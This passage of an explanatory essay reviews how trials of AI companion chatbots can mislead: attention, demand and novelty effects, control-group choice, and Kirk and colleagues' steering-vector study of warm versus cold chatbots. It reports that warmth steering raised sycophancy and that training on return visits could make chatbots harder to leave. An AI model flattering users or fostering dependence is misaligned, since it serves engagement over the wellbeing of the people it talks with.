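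Attention from the study team is easier to deal with. McCarney, Warner and colleagues (2007), in *The Hawthorne Effect*, measured it by adding a second randomisation to a trial of the herbal extract Ginkgo biloba. They randomly assigned 176 people with mild to moderate dementia to one of two schedules:

- intensive follow-up, with full assessments at the start and after two, four and six months;
- minimal follow-up, with a short assessment at the start and a full one after six months.

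Each full assessment took up to two hours at the person's home. After six months the intensive group scored 2.0 points better on a 70-point test of cognition (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9), or about 0.2 SD. McCarney and colleagues point out that standard dementia drugs had about the same benefit in other trials. The Ginkgo extract had no detectable effect.

The extra visits probably did not improve anyone's memory. Practice at the test could explain part of the gain, although the researchers changed the word lists each time. The participants and assessors also knew who was in which group, which may also have affected the scores. The intensive group rated their quality of life 1.4 points lower, on a scale from 13 to 52, perhaps because they had become more honest with a familiar visitor or more aware of their illness. A loneliness trial could have the same problem, since a participant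 who comes to trust the interviewer may admit to more loneliness without having become lonelier.

Comparing Ginkgo with placebo within the same schedule would not have shown any of this, because both groups received the same visits. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* describes a French trial of posters and leaflets for flu vaccination that may be another example. Among the trial's 10,597 patients, vaccination rose by about 3% in both arms, while it fell by 2.4% across the district. The surgeries with posters did no better than those without, so the trial's finding about posters was right even if taking part had changed what the surgeries did.

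Even when researchers give both groups equal attention, that attention inflates the improvement within each group. Comparing the groups is safer, but it relies on attention helping both by the same amount. If a daily message from a researcher already makes people feel less alone, there is less loneliness for the chatbot to relieve, and the trial could understate how much it helps someone who gets no such messages.

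### Answering the same question repeatedly

People often report more distress the first time they answer a questionnaire than they do later, even when nothing in their lives has changed. Researchers call this initial elevation. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes four studies that found it for negative moods, with small to medium effects (roughly 0.2 to 0.5 SD by the usual convention). A study that followed only chatbot users could therefore record a fall in loneliness as large as those in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments even if no one had become less lonely. Loneliness fell slightly in Fang and colleagues' trial, where every group used a chatbot, and initial elevation may account for some of that fall.

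Other researchers have looked for such changes and not found them. *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* describes an experiment in which participants reported their feelings repeatedly for seven days, and the emotions they reported neither rose nor fell systematically. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no initial elevation. Nobody can yet say how much change of this kind to expect in a loneliness trial.

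A control group removes the problem if both groups answer the same questions on the same days and react to them in the same way. They may not react in the same way. According to *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data*, first-interview effects could also distort comparisons with a control group. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long study, the groups did not even answer the same number of questions about loneliness, because the chatbot users rated it twice a day and the control group only once.

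### Guessing what the researchers expect

A demand effect is a change in people's answers or behaviour because they guess what the researchers expect. Drug trials deal with it by giving the control group a placebo, so that nobody knows who is getting the real treatment. That isn't possible here, because people know whether they are chatting with a chatbot or solving a crossword. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, show why random assignment doesn't solve the problem:

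observed difference = true effect + demand effect in treated group − demand effect in control group

If both groups shade their answers by the same amount, the last two terms cancel. But if chatbot users think the researchers hope to see them less lonely and the control group doesn't, the difference between the two demand effects becomes part of the result. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since participants who have read about AI dependence may assume the researchers are looking for harm. Zhao and colleagues had their control group give up AI for one day partly to reduce demand effects.

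De Quidt and colleagues address the problem by deliberately exaggerating it. The researchers tell some people in each group that they expect high scores and tell others that they expect low ones. They write, "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" do more, or less, than they normally would. This is honest because the researchers do expect the instructions to have that effect. The invented loneliness scores below show how this could work in a companion trial with a 100-point scale.

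| | Told to expect less loneliness | Told nothing | Told to expect more loneliness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot group | 44 | 46 | 48 |
| Control group | 50 | 52 | 54 |

The ordinary comparison gives a benefit of 6 points (52 − 46). The researchers get their least favourable estimate, 2 points (50 − 48), by comparing chatbot users who were given a hint to feel lonelier with control participants who were given a hint to feel less lonely. Reversing the hints gives the most favourable estimate, 10 points (54 − 44). The true effect should lie between 2 and 10 points if the hints are stronger than what people would have guessed on their own and most people don't do the opposite of what they hear. In a check with a blunter instruction, only about 5% did the opposite.

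The four-point gaps in the table are realistic if loneliness ratings behave like the tasks that de Quidt and colleagues studied. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, they tried the method on eleven standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger. Hints like the one above produced an average difference of 0.13 SD in behaviour between the "more" and "less" versions, or about four points on a scale with an SD of 30. In one task, people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, and paying them by results raised their effort by 0.67 to 0.75 SD once the researchers allowed for demand.

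A much blunter instruction, "You will do us a favor if you" do more or less, moved behaviour by 0.6 SD on average and widened the range for the key-pressing task to between 0.23 and 1.21 SD. De Freitas and colleagues' result was 0.40 SD, or 12 points on such a scale. Allowing for demand as strong as the mild hint would give a range of 8 to 16 points, and allowing for demand as strong as the blunt instruction would give −6 to 30. So demand probably doesn't explain all of that result, unless participants felt very strong pressure to please. An effect that had shrunk to 3 points by six months would be much less secure, because even the mild hint would give a range of −1 to 7.

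None of the eleven tasks asked people how they felt. A World Bank blogger notes that the participants also played for trivial sums, never met the researchers and had no reason to expect further contact. Field trials are different. In one of his own, the blogger found that firms had over-reported their number of employees, and he mentions a cash-transfer trial in which families over-reported school attendance, more so in the control group. A month-long companion trial with interviews and weekly payments falls somewhere between the two, and researchers could include the hints to find out how much demand matters there.

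### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano controlled for attention more carefully than most researchers. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups earned $110 for completing the study, plus a weekly bonus of $5 for taking part on five days, $7 for six or $10 for all seven. Participants took time-stamped screenshots before and after each session. Guingrich checked every screenshot and interviewed each participant over Zoom at the start and end of the study. Participants received reminders daily in the first week and every three or four days after that.

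It got most people to follow the instructions. Of the 183, 155 finished, and both groups took part on an average of 6.6 days a week. At the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire about friendships, belonging and support) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the margin of error on a simple comparison is about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction. The trial makes a large average effect over three weeks unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one.

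The groups did differ in how much people wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Replika group averaged 1.95 on day 7 and the word-game group 1.46, and the gap was almost the same on day 14. By day 21 it was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the questions don't mention other people, and someone whose needs were unmet would give the same answers. If the trial had stopped after two weeks, the researchers would have reported an effect that was not detectable a week later.

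The paper's main claim comes from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. People who wanted more company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human (coefficient 0.54), and those who saw it as more human reported a larger impact on their social lives (0.30). Multiplying these coefficients gives an indirect effect of 0.16 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.33), a little over half of the total association.

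This is weaker evidence of a cause than the word "mechanism" in the abstract implies. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned the activity, but not how human the chatbot seemed, so general enthusiasm for Replika could have raised both ratings. They measured impact by asking people how much they thought the chatbot had helped or harmed their relationships, and counted help and harm equally. People who saw the chatbot as more human did not score differently on the social health questionnaire. They also mostly thought that it had helped, which does not fit well with the paper's suggestion that the finding may be cause for concern.

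The word-game group raises a further doubt. Participants who attributed more feelings and awareness to the games also reported a larger social impact from them, with a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for Replika. Wordle has no personality, so some of this correlation may come from people who tend to choose high numbers on any scale. However, the first link, between wanting company and seeing a mind, appeared only in the Replika group.

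Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a short survey about whether they had continued the activity. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had continued, and 26 were still playing. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had continued, and six were still chatting. Replika was therefore much less habit-forming than a daily puzzle for people who hadn't gone looking for a companion. Worries about dependence mostly concern people who do look for one, and a trial like this includes few of them.

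### Assigned use and chosen use

People who choose a companion tend to stay with it longer. At least 28% of the Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* still used chatbots about a year later, compared with 9% of the Replika group after four weeks. But the Character.AI users were already established users when the study began, which exaggerates the difference.

Paid participants also differ from ordinary users in how much they chat. The Replika group chatted for a little over three hours, spread almost evenly over the 21 days. Unpaid use of digital tools is far more uneven. *Using Cluster Analysis to Explore Engagement and e-Attainment as Emergent Behavior* cites a review of eleven mental health programmes in which between 7% and 42% of the people who signed up were still moderate users four to six weeks later. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that Character.AI users who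 had been using chatbots for longer also used them more intensively. A paid trial keeps people who would otherwise have given up after two days, and none of its participants chat for as many hours as a devoted user, so its average may describe very few real users.

Motive affects how people experience the same conversation. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, researchers asked participants whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one for five minutes. The AI got higher ratings than the human for empathy and enjoyment only among participants who had preferred it. An automated rating found the AI's replies equally empathic for both groups, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them.

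Assignment also changed which conversation partner people preferred afterwards. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The shift also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human. The same paper reports that in Fang and colleagues' trial, preferences moved towards AI only when the conversations became personal. Guingrich and Graziano asked people to keep sensitive matters out of the chats, which may therefore have made them less likely to continue chatting.

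Study participants also differ from everyday users. Character.AI users with fewer social contacts were slightly more likely to say they came for companionship, and they disclosed more about themselves. Guingrich and Graziano recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and accepted only those with an approval rating of at least 95%. *e-Mental Health Program Usage Patterns in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Sanatkar, Baldwin and colleagues, 2021) notes that people who volunteer for trials may be more motivated to follow the instructions. A trial can end up with conscientious participants who have no particular need for a companion.

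Suppose Replika changes loneliness by 0.5 SD, but only in people who would keep using it without pay, who were 22% of the group. The average change across everyone assigned to it would be 0.11 SD (0.22 × 0.5), well within the trial's margin of error of 0.3 SD. Guingrich and Graziano would most likely have reported no effect, whether those users had become much less lonely or much lonelier.

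## Novelty and declining appeal

Few participants in Guingrich and Graziano's trial kept chatting with Replika once they were no longer paid to. Some of those who stopped may have enjoyed it at first and then tired of it. A novelty effect is a response to something because it is new. The response weakens with repeated exposure, which psychologists call habituation. People habituate to a chatbot while they are still using it, whereas preschool gains fade after the programme ends. Unlike a demand effect, the early enjoyment is genuine, so a fifteen-minute trial measures it accurately, but at its peak, before people have habituated.

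### Computers in the classroom

Education researchers ran into this problem when schools began to buy computers. In *Reconsidering Research on Learning from Media* (1983), the educational psychologist Richard Clark argued that pupils pay more attention and try harder when a teaching medium is new to them, so they learn more until they get used to it. His main evidence was a meta-analysis published that year by Kulik, Bangert and Williams, which Anzalone and Conrad (1984), in *Microcomputers for Basic and Vocational Skills*, list as covering 51 evaluations of computer teaching in secondary schools. Clark reported its results by length of study:

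| Length of study | Advantage of computer teaching |
| --- | --- |
| Four weeks or less | 0.56 SD |
| Five to eight weeks | 0.30 SD |
| More than eight weeks | 0.20 SD |

The average pupil taught by computer would be at the 71st percentile of the control group in the shortest studies and the 58th in the longest.

Novelty is one explanation, but effects could shrink like this even if pupils never tired of computers. In a three-week experiment, researchers can make sure both groups cover the same material on the same days. Over a whole term, pupils miss sessions and teachers improvise, which blurs the difference between the groups. A short study can also test exactly what the computer taught, while a long one is more likely to use a final exam that covers much else.

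College students did not show the same pattern. Kulik, Kulik and Cohen (1980), in *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching*, combined 59 evaluations and found a small overall benefit, which Clark acknowledged was about the same in short and long studies. Computers may have been less novel to college students, or something other than novelty may have produced the secondary-school figures. Comparing short studies with long ones can't show which explanation is right, because they involve different pupils, lessons and tests, so researchers would need to measure the same people repeatedly.

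### Robots and early chatbots

Researchers in human–robot interaction (HRI) expect a novelty effect because most of their participants have never dealt with a robot. *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts* explains that newness often makes people respond more positively, and that the size of the effect depends on what they already know about robots.

In an early field trial, researchers from Kyoto took a humanoid robot called Robovie to a Japanese elementary school for two weeks to encourage children to practise English. It could shake hands, hug, sing and play rock-paper-scissors. The children crowded around it at first, but most lost interest during the second week. The researchers thought the robot's first impression had raised expectations it could not meet.

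For a second trial, the researchers introduced Robovie's behaviours gradually. A child who had never played with the robot saw at most ten of its hundred behaviours, while one who had played for more than three hours could see them all. Robovie also shared small secrets after set amounts of play. After nine hours, for example, it would tell a child that it liked the Hanshin Tigers, a baseball team. This time the class stayed interested for a few weeks, and some children for two months. The gradual introduction may not have caused this, because the researchers did not randomly assign children to the two versions. But if it did, a study of a product designed this way could end before children had seen everything new.

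Chatbots also lost their appeal with repeated use. In *Interview on chatbots* (van Zundert, 2019), Marjolijn Antheunis and Emmelyn Croes of Tilburg University describe asking more than a hundred people, mostly students, to talk to a chatbot called Mitsuku every other day for three weeks. Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs, four times. At first, participants enjoyed talking to it and were impressed by how much it knew, but their enthusiasm fell with each conversation, and most felt disappointed after a few. They complained that it repeated itself, remembered little of earlier chats and sometimes made no sense.

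Those complaints are a poor guide to how people will react to current chatbots, which are far more fluent. Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues (2021), in *Connect With Me*, asked 58 people to chat with Replika for at least five minutes a day over two weeks in the summer of 2020. Those who chatted for longer or more intensely felt more connected to it. But people who liked Replika from the start may have chatted more, so this does not show that repeated use builds the connection.

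People can use an AI companion less and still value it. In interviews, some established Replika users chatted less once the relationship had settled down but still cared about it, much as old friends do. No one knows how long the early enthusiasm lasts. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* found no clear decline among carers who confided in a robot ten times over five weeks, but warns that this may have been too short to see one.

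### Setting how warm a chatbot is

The best evidence on novelty comes from Kirk and colleagues, who randomly assigned how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with each person and measured the same people after each of twenty conversations. A relationship-seeking chatbot, called "warm" below, jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had its own experiences and shows interest in getting closer to the user. A relationship-avoiding chatbot, called "cold" below, is formal and impersonal.

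The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model, which means that anyone can download it and alter its internal numbers. Such a model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is another list of the same length. The researchers added it to the activations at one of the middle layers:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

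The multiplier λ controls how warm or cold the model is. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at λ = 1 it is warmest, and at λ = −1 it is coldest. The trials used λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one warm and one cold. For each pair, the training procedure calculated how far the vector shifted the odds towards the warm reply:

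shift = log(P′ warm ÷ P warm) − log(P′ cold ÷ P cold)

P is the probability that the ordinary model would give that reply, and P′ is the probability with steering. The procedure adjusted the vector until adding it made the shift strongly positive and subtracting it made the shift strongly negative. In a check with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily warmer as λ rose, and its replies stayed coherent.

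Users can undo an instruction to be warm or cold by asking the chatbot for something else, so the researchers steered the model instead, though instructions would have been simpler. When simulated users said things like "act more like a tool", chatbots that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, that test used λ = 1.5 and −1.5, which is stronger steering than anyone received in the trials. The weaker steering in the trials may have been easier to override.

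The vector increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as well as warmth. Sycophancy on the researchers' tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. If people grew tired of the warm chatbots, the sycophancy may be part of the reason.

### Twenty conversations

In the month-long trial, 2,028 people signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation. They chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot's warmth, the subject (emotional and personal matters, or UK policy), and whether the chatbot had access to summaries of earlier chats. Of those who started, 91% finished, and dropout was similar in every group. This matters because a cold chatbot would seem to become more appealing over time if the people who disliked it dropped out.

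After each chat, people rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. In the first session, they rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

Habituation explains only part of this change. From the first session to the twentieth, ratings of the warm chatbots fell by about 3.2 points (0.17 per session), while ratings of the cold ones rose by about 3.6 (0.19 per session). Slightly more than half of the change in the gap between them therefore came from rising ratings of the cold chatbots.

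These figures come from straight lines fitted to all the ratings. If the lines continued, the cold chatbots would become the more engaging ones in the seventh week, but the ratings may level off before then. The advantage shrank over the month, but the study was too short to show whether the last 4 points would also have disappeared.

By contrast, people rated the warm and cold chatbots as equally helpful, to within about two points, and this did not change detectably over the month. If participants had simply become bored with the study or careless with the sliders, their helpfulness ratings should have drifted too.

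Talking about feelings also had a novelty effect. At first, people who talked about their feelings found the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed policy did. That advantage shrank by 0.22 points a session, which would put them about 1.6 points behind by the end. Averaged over the month, they rated the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful than the policy group did.

In this trial, memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful the chatbot was, even though it seems an obvious remedy for repetitive conversation and Mitsuku's users had complained about that chatbot's poor memory. People did notice the memory. Those whose chatbot had the summaries gave an average answer of 84 out of 100 when asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33 for the others.

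Chatbots with warmth set to λ = 0.5 were the most engaging, and the warmer ones at λ = 1 were somewhat less appealing. The trials included only these two warm settings, so the most appealing setting could be somewhat above or below 0.5. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own at λ = 0.28.

### When people warm to a system

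People came to like the cold chatbots more as they got used to them, an effect called familiarisation. This may be because they learned what to ask a formal assistant, or stopped expecting it to be friendly. A short trial would therefore underestimate the chatbots' long-run appeal.

The results for both kinds of chatbot could also reflect a change in what people were comparing them with. People probably arrived with expectations from using ChatGPT or something similar. Compared with those expectations, a λ = 1 chatbot is strikingly friendly and a λ = −1 chatbot strikingly stiff. On this account, each person's own chatbot comes to seem normal after a few weeks, so the ratings of the two kinds move closer together. Someone who rates the cold chatbot higher in week four may therefore not enjoy it any more than before. Asking people to try the other kind at the end and choose between them would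 help to tell these explanations apart, but the trial did not include such a test.

Short studies could miss benefits of AI companions as well as harms, because people's reactions can change as they get used to a companion. Some people feel silly talking about their worries to a machine. If they get over this after ten conversations, a one-session trial would understate how much a companion can help them. The same trial would overstate the benefit for people who are charmed at first and then get bored. The average benefit in a short trial can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how many people of each kind take part.

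### Mood and health

People who talked about emotional subjects also rated their mood before and after each chat. The warm chatbots left them in a better mood than the cold ones, by an average of 2.5 points out of 100. The mood improvement from warm chatbots also shrank by 0.12 points a session, or about 2.3 points over the month. The decline with cold chatbots was 0.04 points a session, which could be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as habituation to warmth. That is plausible, but a significant decline for warm chatbots and a non-significant one for cold chatbots do not show that the two declines differ.

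Before and after the month, everyone filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into two scores:

- for emotional health, the difference between warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05);
- for social health, it was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10).

These null results are informative because this trial would almost certainly have found an effect of 0.2 SD, which Guingrich and Graziano's trial could easily have missed. In De Freitas and colleagues' single-session experiments, a caring chatbot reduced loneliness by 0.38 SD more than an unemotional assistant did. But after a month of short daily chats, any benefit people got from a warm manner during the conversations had led to very little improvement in their health.

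The paper's abstract goes further and reports that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The randomised comparison doesn't support this, because everyone in it used a chatbot. If warm and cold chatbots had helped equally, the comparison would still have shown no difference between them.

Kirk and colleagues used their other trial to judge the effect of use itself. Its 1,506 participants had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes, then answered a follow-up survey about a month later without chatting again in between. People who had discussed policy for a month had better emotional health than this group, by 0.09 SD, while people who had discussed their feelings were no different (0.01 SD). The printed confidence interval for the 0.09 figure runs from 0.08 to 0.25, which is so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

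The bigger problem is that the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials. Both samples came from the same pool, and the researchers adjusted for initial health, but people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may have more time or steadier lives than people who sign up for a single session. The comparison is therefore suggestive at best, including where it favours AI use.

In the month-long trial, where assignment was random, talking about feelings left people with very slightly worse emotional health than talking about policy, by 0.06 SD. Together with the comparison between trials, this suggests that the emotional chats were unhelpful rather than harmful.

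### Liking and wanting

The paper's most worrying claim is that people came to want the warm chatbots more while liking them less. This distinction comes from addiction research, where liking is the pleasure of an experience and wanting is the motivation to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a long-term smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure, and many people pick up their phones all day without enjoying what they find.

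Kirk and colleagues measured liking with the daily ratings. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, they asked people how much they agreed with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". They also asked about several other aspects of the relationship. The figures below compare warm with cold chatbots, on scales of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
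| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Sad that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for warm |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for warm |
| Seemed more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | No clear change |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end only |

Kirk and colleagues argue that the decline in people's enjoyment of chatbots differs from the way enjoyment of a new friend or partner wears off, which isn't usually called addiction. In a healthy relationship, people feel better understood over time. In their study, that feeling declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warm chatbots.

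The rise in sadness is harder to interpret. It averaged 1.9 points a week across all the chatbots, but most of it came in the fourth week. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but on the last it meant losing the chatbot for good, along with some easy paid work. Participants could therefore have reported more sadness on the last Friday without having become any more attached since week one.

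The end of the study is still informative, because people often find out how attached they are to something when they lose it. The study ended for everyone, so its ending can't explain why people with warm chatbots were sadder. But the ending does weaken the claim that attachment was growing. The part of the rise in sadness specific to warmth was small. On the fitted lines, sadness rose by about seven points between the first and last Fridays with the warm chatbots and by about four and a half with the cold ones, and the statistical evidence for a difference was borderline (p = 0.045). If the researchers had ended the trial after two weeks for a random half of the participants, they could have compared how sad people were to stop after two weeks and after four.

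Reliance is arguably a better measure of wanting. It was measured by asking people whether they wished they could talk to the AI about problems between sessions, and whether they had used its information or advice. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the warm chatbots. It also became more common among people who talked about their feelings, whose lead over the policy group grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Some of that lead is unsurprising, since people discussing a difficult boss have more use for advice than people discussing tax.

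The researchers also used a measure that did not rely on self-reports. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. In the month-long trial, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the rest (66 against 36). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in the single-session trial, which implies that roughly 28% did so there.

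This supports the idea that repeated use builds some attachment, with the same caveat that different people volunteered for the two trials. It is weaker evidence that warmth has an effect. People said goodbye most often at λ = 0.5, but they also did so fairly often with the coldest chatbots, and the overall difference between warm and cold was not significant.

After a month of use, people who had chatted with warm chatbots scored 5.8 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future than those who had chatted with cold ones. In the single-session trial the difference was 1.3 points, well within the range of chance. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure, but the two groups were also asked at different times. The month-long group answered on the last day of use, and the single-session group answered about a month after their only chat. The effect may depend on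 how many conversations people have, or it may fade after the last one. A follow-up of the month-long group would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The researchers suggest that use could lead to more use, because the people who were saddest to stop were also the most likely to want AI companionship later. But this is a correlation, and someone who liked the idea of an AI friend from the beginning would probably score high on both measures.

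### One person in 23

Averages can hide a small group who fare badly, so Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals. They fitted one line to each person's liking and another to their sadness on Fridays, then sorted people by whether each line rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. This profile was more common with warm chatbots than with cold ones. The paper expresses the difference as a number needed to harm, borrowed from medicine:

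number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with warm − share affected with cold)

The number needed to harm was 23, meaning one extra person had the profile for every 23 who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. Roughly 25% of people who used a warm chatbot had the profile, compared with 21% of those who used a cold one, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. The number needed to harm was 11 for people who discussed their feelings with a warm chatbot, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one.

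This result does not show that one user in 23 became dependent. The method counts only the direction of each line, so a person whose liking fell by half a point and whose sadness rose by half a point has the same profile as someone who was bored with the chatbot and desperate to keep it. The line for wanting is based on only four Fridays, the last of which was the end of the study. Answers like these also may not measure dependence.

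The profile also repeats what the averages had already shown. Wanting rose for 68% of people, helped by that last Friday, so the "dependency" group differed from the largest group mainly in whether liking fell. Liking fell more often with warm chatbots, as the average ratings would suggest, so the one-in-23 figure partly reflects the novelty effect.

The statistical evidence is also weak. The researchers used one-sided tests, which test for a difference only in the expected direction and so require less evidence for significance. The p-value was 0.025. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.05, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to nearly nine extra cases per hundred people. The comparison that combined warmth with emotional subjects has stronger support (p = 0.002), but it has the same classification problems.

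### Training on first impressions

Companies usually train chatbots partly by asking people to rate replies or choose the better one, then adjusting the model to produce more of what people preferred. Kirk and colleagues point out that these judgements typically come from single conversations, which is when a warm manner is most appealing.

A developer might have to choose between two changes to a cold chatbot. The first makes it warm, which in this trial raised engagement by 11 points in the first session and 4 in the twentieth. The second is a hypothetical improvement, perhaps clearer explanations, that raises engagement by 6 points in every session. The warm version would be rated higher in first conversations, by 11 points to 6, but lower in twentieth conversations, by 4 to 6. If the developer trains each new model on first impressions, the preference for warmth can build up from one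 model to the next, although no one has decided that it is good for users.

The trial did not test this directly, since nobody trained a model on the ratings. First impressions correctly favored the warm chatbots, which were still slightly ahead after twenty sessions, but exaggerated their lead. The 100 models that the researchers scored became warmer by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. This trend is consistent with short-term ratings pushing models toward warmth, but also with companies deciding to make their products friendlier.

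An obvious remedy is to collect ratings from people who have used a model for several weeks. Tracking how often users come back would also capture longer-term behaviour, but people return to things they want, including things they no longer much like. A developer who trained for return visits could make a chatbot harder to leave without making it more enjoyable.

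## What the chatbot is compared with, and the human contact it may replace

Whether a chatbot looks harmful can depend on what it is compared with. The emotional chats that Kirk and colleagues studied looked slightly harmful compared with a month of policy chats, but not compared with a single session. The researchers suggest that another use of the time might have done more good.

In the invented example below, everyone starts at 50 on a 100-point loneliness scale, and researchers measure them again after four weeks.

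| Daily activity | Loneliness after four weeks | Chatbot users compared with this group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatting with a chatbot | 44 | |
| Sitting quietly | 48 | 4 points less lonely |
| Writing a journal | 44 | No difference |
| Texting another person | 40 | 4 points lonelier |

The chatbot's users become six points less lonely whichever control group the researchers choose. But the chatbot would look helpful compared with sitting quietly, no different from writing in a journal, and harmful compared with texting. It leaves people worse off only if they would otherwise have been texting someone.

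Real trials differ in the same way. De Freitas and colleagues' companion had a bigger advantage over a bot that declined most requests than over an ordinary assistant. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of trials with university students, found that chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.41 SD compared with control groups that got little or nothing. It found no reliable difference in two comparisons of a chatbot called MYLO with an active conversational control, but the confidence interval ran from −0.58 to 0.91 SD, so MYLO could have been much better or much worse than the alternative.

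Researchers have argued about control groups for years. The US National Institutes of Health set up an expert panel to produce a framework for choosing them, according to *Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health*. Trial reports tend to describe the control condition poorly, according to *Estimating the true effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions under variable comparator conditions*, so readers often can't check the choice.

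### Usual life is a mixture

For a safety judgment, the comparison that matters most is with whatever people would have done without the chatbot. Some would have done nothing, some would have watched television and some would have phoned a sister. The average effect is then a weighted sum:

average effect = sum of (share who would otherwise do an activity × effect compared with that activity)

Suppose half the users in the table would otherwise sit quietly, 30% would write in a journal and 20% would text someone. The chatbot then makes them 1.2 points less lonely on average (0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.2 × 4). If instead 20% would sit quietly and 50% would text someone, the chatbot makes them 1.2 points lonelier on average.

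Economists faced a similar problem when evaluating the Head Start preschools. Kline and Walters (2016), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, found that Head Start did more for children who would not otherwise have gone to preschool. They estimated that about a third of participants would otherwise have attended competing preschools, so a simple comparison understated its benefit to children with no alternative. An average for companion users could likewise combine a benefit for someone alone at three in the morning with a loss for someone who would otherwise have gone out.

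### A chatbot, a fellow student or one sentence a day

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, compared a chatbot with two quite different alternatives. They randomly assigned 296 students in their first semester of university to one of three daily activities for two weeks:

- chatting with Sam, a chatbot that played a supportive friend;
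- texting a randomly chosen first-year student who was also in the study;
- writing one sentence about their day.

The researchers tried to give the chatbot, Sam, the best chance of reducing loneliness. They told it to validate feelings, show enthusiasm for good news and ask follow-up questions, and they gave it a memory of earlier chats, Li explains in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, an interview with Hepburn. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date, so a current chatbot might do better. Students in both texting groups sent about eight to ten messages a day.

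Everyone completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and on day 15. Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a peer and by around 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the peer group's improvement was statistically significant. If the scores had the same average and spread as in Fang and colleagues' trial, loneliness fell by about 0.26 standard deviations in the peer group and about 0.06 in each of the others.

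Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing their sentence, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Researchers who measured only how people felt after a chat would have reported a success.

The finding that the chatbot, Sam, was "no more effective than journaling" is less precise than it sounds. With roughly 99 students in each group, a simple comparison has a margin of error of nearly 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, although adjusting for initial loneliness would narrow it. The study could therefore have missed a small benefit or a small harm from Sam.

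Li suspects that students need to give support as well as receive it. Her team used a language model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations. Sam's messages scored higher for empathy than the human partners' messages, but students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li's explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody randomly assigned how much support the students gave.

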